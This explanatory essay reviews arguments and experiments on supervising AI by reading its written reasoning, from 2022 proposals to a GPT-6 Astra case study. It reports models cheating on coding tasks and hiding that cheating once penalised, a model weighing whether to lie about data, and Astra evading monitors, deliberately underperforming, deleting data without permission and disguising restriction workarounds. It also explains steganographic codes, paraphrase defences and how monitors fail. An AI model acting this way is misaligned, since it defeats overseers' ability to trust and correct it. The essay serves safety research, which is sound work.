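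Someone else suggested paraphrasing the training data to remove any hidden code while keeping its meaning. Roger had already been considering similar changes to what models write. Gwern expected hidden codes to appear within a few years and thought they might already exist. The paraphrase test of July 2023 found no sign of such a code in Anthropic's model.

### Choosing two out of three

Even if models don't develop codes, Gwern doubted that supervising their reasoning could work for very capable systems. Gwern used chess endgame tables to argue that developers can't have superhuman ability, an accurate trace and a readable trace together. The trace of a superhuman system would either accurately record thinking that people can't follow or give a simplified story of the kind adults tell children.

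Gwern expected models' reasoning to become more human-like as they approached human ability and less human-like once they surpassed it. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero followed this pattern. As they improved, they chose the same moves as human experts more often, then less often after they surpassed the experts.

Roger answered that a human-level system would be enough for a lot of safety research. Relying on such a system would require AI companies to hold back from building something more powerful when they could, which he found scary but not impossible.

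Gwern's examples also don't show that every superhuman result is unreadable. Mathematicians can follow a proof that none of them would have found, and they can use it to check the result even if the system discovered the result another way. Being able to check a result helps much less when the overseer wants to know why a model chose a plan.

### The conflict in the 2022 proposals

Rewarding a model for steps that people approve of also puts pressure on it to write reasoning that looks good, which is what Roger feared.

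Ought accepted training that could pressure a system to persuade its supervisor. One of its examples is a system that advises a business on hiring and product launches. The outcome-based version learns from the company's profits, while the process-based version learns to imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance. The process-based version could learn to make a weak plan sound convincing. Ought relied on small steps with little hidden computation to prevent this, though it would accept small amounts of outcome-based training in systems that were otherwise process-based.

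Lanham suggested two approaches without choosing between them. Her filter would put no pressure on the reasoning text, but training on people's approval of the reasoning would put direct pressure on it, as she recognised.

Roger wanted to avoid strong reinforcement learning on the text altogether. In the discussion of his November post, he explained that such training gives a model many chances to develop "coordination with itself", such as a code or a fixed plan for deception. He thought picking the best of several answers was much safer because it gives the model no such chances.

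The mathematics experiments with step rewards later showed models exploiting the networks that judged their steps. Ought's method is therefore safer where people can check each step themselves than where a learned judge has to do it for them.

### What happens when developers penalise bad thoughts

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a situation much like the one in the table above. According to the essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, they studied a frontier reasoning model that earned rewards for completing coding tasks and sometimes cheated by making unfinished tasks look finished.

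A monitor caught about 60% of instances of the most common kinds of cheating when it saw only the model's code, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning. The model often wrote what it was about to do, with phrases like "let's hack". This is strong evidence that reasoning traces can be useful to overseers even when they are incomplete.

The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating. It continued to cheat but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning traces, as Lanham had warned.

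The result also shows the limits of counting serial steps. A model can evidently fake a finished coding task without writing out enough planning to reveal what it is doing. A far more complicated plan might require enough written planning to reveal it, but nobody can safely test this by training a model to hide one.

### Odd wording when only answers count

Applying no training pressure to the traces avoids giving the model an incentive to hide bad thoughts, but it also gives the model no reason to keep the text readable. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published traces from OpenAI's o3 model. In one, o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding whether to lie about scientific data. Readers can guess the meaning of some of its unusual words. "Watchers" apparently refers to human overseers, and "fudge"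 to sabotage. Other words seem to change meaning from one passage to the next.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this with changes in human languages. People shorten words and give old ones new meanings, but the need to be understood limits how far they can go. The Old English word for "blessed" took about a thousand years to become "silly". No listener has to understand a reasoning trace, and an answer gets the same reward whether or not a person could have followed the reasoning. Training could therefore change a model's language much faster.

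A familiar word with a new meaning may be more dangerous for a monitor than obvious nonsense. An overseer who sees nonsense knows that something is wrong, but could mistake a word like "fudge" for a harmless remark about rounding a number.

The drift hasn't been steady so far. The essay describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more readable than o3, and the traces of Anthropic's and Google's models as mostly plain English. It suggests that OpenAI corrected the problem deliberately, but doesn't say how. Training on cleaner examples before reinforcement learning would put less pressure on the traces than penalising strange words during reinforcement learning. Penalising strange words would, in turn, create less pressure to hide a plan than penalising the plan itself, though it would still reward text for looking like ordinary English.

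Roger's prediction now looks too strong, at least for released models. Developers have used a great deal of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI still describes its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. However, OpenAI is judging its own models, and readable reasoning can still be incomplete.

### Rewriting the trace

Roger had acknowledged that someone might find a way to keep RLHF from teaching models to hide information. In 2023, he and Ryan Greenblatt, then both at Redwood Research, tested one possible method, in which a second, weaker model paraphrases the reasoning trace so that it keeps its meaning but loses any code hidden in the exact wording.

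They first showed that a language model can be taught to use a code. They gave GPT-3.5 political questions with a short biography of the user and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography might say that the user was born in 1950 and disliked the president elected when they were 22. To work out the user's politics, the model has to calculate that the election was in 1972, recall that Richard Nixon won it, and conclude that the user is probably liberal.

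When GPT-3.5 had to answer directly, it matched the user's politics 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then trained it to begin with one of 18 sentences, each a code for one presidential election from 1952 to 2020. For 1972 it wrote "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." With these openings, the model matched the user's politics 80% of the time, although nothing in the text suggested that it was trying to please anyone. Random opening sentences didn't help, so the gain came from the code rather than the extra words. Even with 2,000 examples, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of the six training runs.

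If models could do this in general, Roger's limit on serial steps would no longer protect overseers. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a hidden code would let unseen reasoning continue from one token to the next, so the limit would grow with the length of the trace.

To test the defence, they didn't wait for models to invent codes. They built codes themselves, using made-up acronyms, different opening sentences, watermarks and schemes that GPT-4 thought up. In each trial, the encoder hid a random message of *n* bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. If the decoder recovered it perfectly in a fraction *f* of trials, they estimated the hidden information per answer as

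*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2^*n* − 1)/(1 − *f*))

For example, recovering a 30-bit message one time in ten counts as about 2.5 bits. After paraphrasing, almost every code conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer. The researchers put the limit at 3 bits per kilobyte of text, provided the paraphraser also sees the question and a separate check penalises suspicious answers. By comparison, the word choices in answers from one of their models, Llama 2, contained about 600 bits per kilobyte.

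At roughly four characters per token, a 1,000-token trace is about 4 kilobytes long and could still carry 12 hidden bits after paraphrasing. That is far too little for a long chain of intermediate results, but one bit is enough to encode a decision to sabotage a task. Paraphrasing is therefore a much better defence against hidden calculation than against a hidden signal.

In October 2023, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output would have raised the price by only 5%, but the response time by about 50%. The paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on mathematics questions, but quality fell by 8% on a more varied set of requests.

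The paraphraser also has to be too weak to decode hidden messages but strong enough to understand the text it rewrites. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a program in which the order of two function calls might carry a message. A weak paraphraser may detect this possibility but be unable to determine whether swapping the calls would break the program. The problem gets worse as the gap widens between the most capable model and the most capable model that developers trust.

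Their codes were also fixed in advance, whereas a model in training can adapt. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models were explicitly trained to communicate secretly past a paraphraser, and succeeded. It suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one after release, in the hope that a code that gets past the first will fail against the second. Using a paraphraser during training could also slow the drift in wording, because the model would perform worse whenever it wrote something the paraphraser couldn't interpret.

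### Can models control their reasoning on purpose?

A model might also deliberately hide its reasoning, without being trained to, if it knew someone was watching. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tests a simpler version of the ability to do this. Models receive a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a particular word to every sentence. The test has more than 13,000 tasks based on existing science, general knowledge and programming benchmarks.

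None of the 13 reasoning models followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. The models usually understood the instruction, and many kept failing to follow it even after writing in their traces that they were failing.

Larger models did somewhat better, but all the open models tested for this did worse when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems cut the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Prompts optimised to improve control worked on the instructions they were designed for, but not on new ones, such as an instruction to leave out the spaces between words.

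These results are reassuring about a model that decides on the spot to hide its reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about training against a monitor, because training can change what a model writes without the model deliberately controlling its text. OpenAI acknowledges that direct pressure on traces could still make them less useful, and that it doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. A model that can't avoid capital letters might still be able to leave out one incriminating sentence, which would be enough to hide some dangerous plans.

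### Rules for developers, and pressure by accident

Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. By 2026, OpenAI had committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. It also said that, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it would use the system cards published with new models to report how well those models can control their traces.

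The important word in OpenAI's commitment is "directly". A developer can keep the promise and still put pressure on traces in other ways.

Training a model's answers can also change its reasoning, partly because the same weights produce both. For instance, developers train models to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* argues that this can also teach a model to avoid visibly considering such a request in its reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning.

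Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to leave evidence of cheating out of its reasoning, even when the grader reads only its answers. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, a good result makes every token that led to it more likely, including the tokens in the reasoning trace. Suppose a model that writes "I'll fake this test" in its trace often goes on to mention the fake in its answer, and the grader marks the answer down. Training then makes the sentence in the trace less likely too. Traces that never mention the fake tend to lead to answers that don't mention it either, which score higher, so training makes those traces more likely.

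People can also put this pressure on the reasoning indirectly. If a company shows users a summary of the reasoning and asks which response they prefer, they will probably choose the one that sounds confident and harmless. Researchers who notice a plan to deceive users may change the training data or the prompt without grading the trace. Over time, they fix only the problems that appear in traces. The essay concludes that even a strict rule against training on traces can't fully prevent this, because people read traces in order to act on them. A company that never acted on them would avoid the pressure but get no safety benefit from reading them.

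Models may also learn from their training data that people read their reasoning and retrain models whose reasoning looks dangerous. A model could use that information to hide such reasoning, though OpenAI's results suggest that current models would have trouble doing so reliably.

The essay describes two ways to reduce accidental pressure. Developers could use one model for the reasoning and another for the answer, so that training the answer to look good never changes the weights that produce the reasoning. OpenAI has also experimented with "confessions", a separate output in which a model reports on its own behaviour and is rewarded only for honesty. Using separate models would remove the most direct way that training on answers affects the reasoning, but some pressure could remain because researchers would still read the reasoning and fix what they found.

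## Which premises does each argument need?

All four texts from 2022–2023 conclude that people can supervise an AI by reading its work, but they start from different assumptions. Training pressure on the reasoning text would therefore invalidate some of their arguments and barely affect others.

The table compares six of those assumptions. "Required" means that the conclusion doesn't follow without the premise. "Helpful" means that the premise supports the conclusion but something else could replace it.

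| Premise | Ought, April 2022 | Lanham, August 2022 | Roger, November 2022 | Roger, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks break into steps people can check | Required: people demonstrate or grade each piece | Helpful: Selection-Inference splits up the work, but an ordinary trace will do | Not used: the model writes the way its training text does | Helpful: his safe system passes subtasks between models, but one long scratchpad also counts |
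| One forward pass is too shallow for a dangerous plan | Helpful: engineers can shrink each component instead | Helpful: she would remove layers to make a model depend on its text | Required: planning a deception takes too many serial steps | Required: this is one of the three hypotheses |
| Models imitate human text | Helpful: models can copy demonstrations, but grading also works | Helpful: it supplies readable steps, which she would then test | Required: the model has only learned to predict text | Required: pretraining makes English the easiest language to reason in |
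| Traces are free of training pressure | Not used: the proposal rewards steps | Helpful: her filter relies on it, but her other option is to train on approval | Required: he expects RLHF to defeat supervision | Helpful: altering the text could remove hidden information instead |
| Text-based systems stay competitive | Helpful: many important tasks have no results to train on | Required: nobody would adopt a much weaker model | Required: purely predictive models have to reach AGI first | Required: text has to beat other ways of reasoning |
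| Overseers catch what is written | Required: a bad step has to look bad to the grader | Required: the filter has to recognise deception | Required: readers have to notice the first thought of hiding | Required: almost no dangerous plan may slip through |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lanham said her models would have to be competitive, but as Roger pointed out in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, she didn't argue that they would be. Roger's three hypotheses don't include a claim about overseers, so his entry in the last row refers to the safe system he sketched.

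### Removing one premise at a time

If important tasks don't break into pieces people can judge, as Byrnes argued with his example of aeroplane bolts, Ought's proposal fails for those tasks because people have nothing to grade. Lanham can still test and read an ordinary reasoning trace. Roger loses only one possible design for a safe system, because he regarded factored cognition as one kind of translucent thoughts. He wrote in March 2023 that Ought had moved on to another project and that he knew of nobody else working on factored cognition.

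The depth of a forward pass matters most to Roger's arguments. Both fail if a model can plan a takeover without writing out its reasoning. This would also weaken Lanham's proposal. Her tests could still expose a model whose answers don't depend on its text, but she would have to force models to use the text. Ought's proposal is affected least. A component that sees one paragraph from a clinical trial has little information to plot with, however many layers it has, and someone checks its output. A capable network might still guess what the larger project is. Engineers could switch to smaller networks, but that would revive Byrnes's doubt about whether such a system can do useful work.

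Roger's November argument fails as soon as models stop writing like people. His March argument can tolerate some drift, as long as the text doesn't become mostly opaque. Lanham's tests might reveal a private language, since rewording the trace would then lower the model's accuracy, but the overseer still couldn't read it. Ought has some protection because a person can mark down a step they don't understand, which keeps the steps readable but not necessarily honest.

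Training pressure on the traces also defeats the November argument. It weakens Roger's March argument and Lanham's filter, which would then both need a defence such as paraphrasing. Ought's argument does not depend on the absence of this pressure, but it does require graders that are hard to fool.

If text-based systems can't compete, the arguments may still be correct, but about systems that nobody builds. This would weaken Roger's argument most, because he was predicting what the first AGIs would look like. Ought's argument would still apply to tasks whose results arrive too late to train on.

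Every argument needs the premise that overseers will notice problems visible in the text. Ought gives its overseers the easiest job, since each of them checks one small step, but a plan spread over many innocent-looking steps could get past all of them.

Unlike the others, Lanham's proposal also requires the trace to be complete and causally responsible for the answer. Experiments in which models follow a hint without mentioning it therefore count against her proposal more than Roger's, which allows for made-up explanations.

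### Greenblatt's version: weak forward passes

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt used Roger's argument in a forum debate started by someone who thought the AIs of the time could teach researchers almost nothing about aligning AGI. Greenblatt replied that AIs no smarter than people could still transform the world. He thought that with a perfectly aligned system that matched human ability and ran a hundred times as fast, people could do far more alignment research in a year than anyone had done so far.

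Such systems might also have what he called weak forward passes, meaning they couldn't do any non-trivial consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions by working out what they would lead to) without writing the reasoning down. He gave a probability of about 15% that AI would automate research and development while its forward passes were still that weak.

Greenblatt dropped Roger's limit of 2,000 layers and set a stricter test. Under Roger's hypothesis, a model may do some scheming internally, as long as it can't work out a plan to defeat humanity that way. Greenblatt required that the model be unable to do any significant scheming internally. His version therefore covers smaller deceptions that Roger had left out, but a real model is less likely to meet it. Greenblatt separately stated that researchers would have to rule out steganography and similar problems. If they could, most of the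 usual stories about AIs that scheme against their developers would no longer apply.

His 15% covers only the combination of automated research and weak forward passes, so it isn't directly comparable to Roger's 20% for all three hypotheses.

The person who started the debate objected that a system able to automate all research must be able to reason about consequences. Greenblatt basically agreed, but said the system could do this reasoning in text. Another participant thought the probability was well above 15%, and compared such a system to a person who does all their conscious thinking in inner speech. If that person couldn't use inner speech to scheme, they might be an excellent alignment researcher but very bad at scheming.

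A third participant accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but thought it was a mistake to assume that steganography wouldn't occur, because developers' training methods would probably reward it. This participant also considered reasoning in text a temporary stage. Many people were already working on designs that didn't need it, and the participant guessed that these would arrive at about the same time as AGI.

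One of the debate's two suggestions for keeping Roger's premises true was a rule that models above a certain size may pass information back to themselves through words or images but not through hidden internal states. The third participant thought such a rule was unlikely to pass until researchers understood faithful reasoning better, though it would be easier to introduce before companies had invested in the alternative.

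The other suggestion was to replace RLHF with fine-tuning on answers written by experts, so that no reward could teach a model to hide information. The participants disagreed about the cost. A full training run on a trillion tokens of expert writing would take a million experts writing a million tokens each, which comes to $100 billion at $100,000 per expert. The proposer wanted expert answers only for a final round of fine-tuning, and only where the model's answer was inadequate, which would cost far less. But ordinary pretraining data now includes text from other models, so fine-tuning on expert answers wouldn't fully restore Roger's assumption that a model learns only from people.

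### Needing to write, and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning. Its authors include Roger, Greenblatt and researchers from the leading AI companies. The warning about fragile monitoring mentioned earlier comes from the same paper.

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task without using the text as working memory (necessity), or because it tends to write things down even when it could manage without (propensity). Suppose a model that manages a company's servers can disable a log with one command. It doesn't need to write "I'll switch off the log so nobody sees this", but it may do so anyway, and an overseer can then catch it.

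Roger and Greenblatt based their arguments mainly on necessity. Much of monitoring's success in practice may come from propensity, as when models write "Let's hack" before cheating on a coding task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much each contributes. Propensity is easier to lose, since a penalty for long traces could teach a model to skip steps, and a model could become less open if it learned that people read its reasoning. Necessity lasts until models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

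Korbak and colleagues derive what they call the externalized reasoning property from the necessity of reasoning in text. The property holds if transformers must use their written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks and people can understand that reasoning by default. The authors believed the models of 2025 had this property.

This version of the argument no longer uses Roger's figure of 2,000 layers or his forecast about the first AGIs. It also doesn't require a model that has only learned to imitate. It relies on the expectation that the habits of human language from pretraining will last through later training, at least for a while.

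They are also more careful about what necessity proves. Even on a hard task, the trace might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden, as in the security audit described earlier. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect more exceptions as people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks.

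The biggest change from Roger's November post concerns reinforcement learning, which he had treated as the source of opaque reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that it can make traces more revealing than those of an ordinary chatbot. When a chatbot reasons in its reply, training pushes that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, just like the rest of the reply. If a developer rewards a reasoning model only for its final answers, training doesn't directly push the trace to look good, so the trace can contain an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. But they share Roger's concern that this kind of training may make the text drift away from ordinary language.

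They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training could go back to an earlier version. But they thought a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning steps if this made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, so their position doesn't entirely rule out Ought's approach.

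### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra does a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a mathematics problem, or whether its code cheats. The score is essentially the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72.

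When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and some traces were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length.

The gap didn't close on a set of health questions whose prompts included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer could sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

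The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It estimated how long people take to solve competition mathematics problems that a model gets right half the time in a single forward pass. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra, about 8.6 times the 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its estimate too high.

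AISI also told the models how to write their reasoning. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. Astra's control dropped considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. In OpenAI's earlier study, which used different tasks and instructions, no model exceeded 15.4%. AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

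OpenAI tested this and found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without a monitor noticing. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This supports the argument from necessity, but the mathematics results suggest that the argument applies to fewer tasks for Astra than for Sol.

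OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Some of that difference could come from the monitor being worse at reading Astra, but probably not all of it. The serious category includes visible actions such as deleting data without permission, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

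### Which premises could have failed?

The Astra results don't test whether tasks break into checkable steps, but they bear on the other five premises:

- **One forward pass is too shallow.** The mathematics results show that Astra can do much more in one pass than Sol. They don't show that it can fit a plan to defeat humanity into one.
- **Models imitate human text.** Astra's compressed style and unclear phrases suggest some drift, although people can still follow most of its reasoning.
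- **Traces are free of training pressure.** OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the traces. Indirect pressure remains possible, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would count a reward for brevity as grading.
- **Text-based systems stay competitive.** Astra still reasons in text, but part of its architecture reportedly lets it do more between tokens.
- **Overseers catch what is written.** On some coding tasks, Astra described a way around a restriction as ordinary tidying of the code, and the monitor was less likely to object.

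The four texts of 2022–2023 also did not treat a model's propensity to put its reasoning into words as a separate premise. OpenAI says that Astra seems to have both less need and less of a tendency to do so.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. If the number of loops is small, this is compatible with Jakub Pachocki's statement comparing the depth of OpenAI's frontier models with GPT-4's, so his statement is weaker evidence against hidden reasoning than it first appears.

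*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra to use many loops and has limited the number for now. OpenAI could then easily raise the limit under competitive pressure. Even if it never did, other developers might build models with more and more loops. The post credits Greenblatt with both concerns.

Counting loops may not be enough, either. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions in the text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some looped designs let an early loop at a new position read what a late loop stored at an old one. A result can then return to the start of the network without being written as text. With four loops per token, a model that writes 1,000 tokens could chain up to 4,000 loops, even if the tokens were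 meaningless filler. Korbak and colleagues' claim that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text would not hold for such a model. Whether Astra shares its stored numbers in this way is not public.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing. OpenAI found that the two increased together, and that Astra's control, unlike that of previous models, grew especially during reinforcement learning. It is still investigating why and has not published a cause. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki has said that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", though such monitoring remains the company's main bet.
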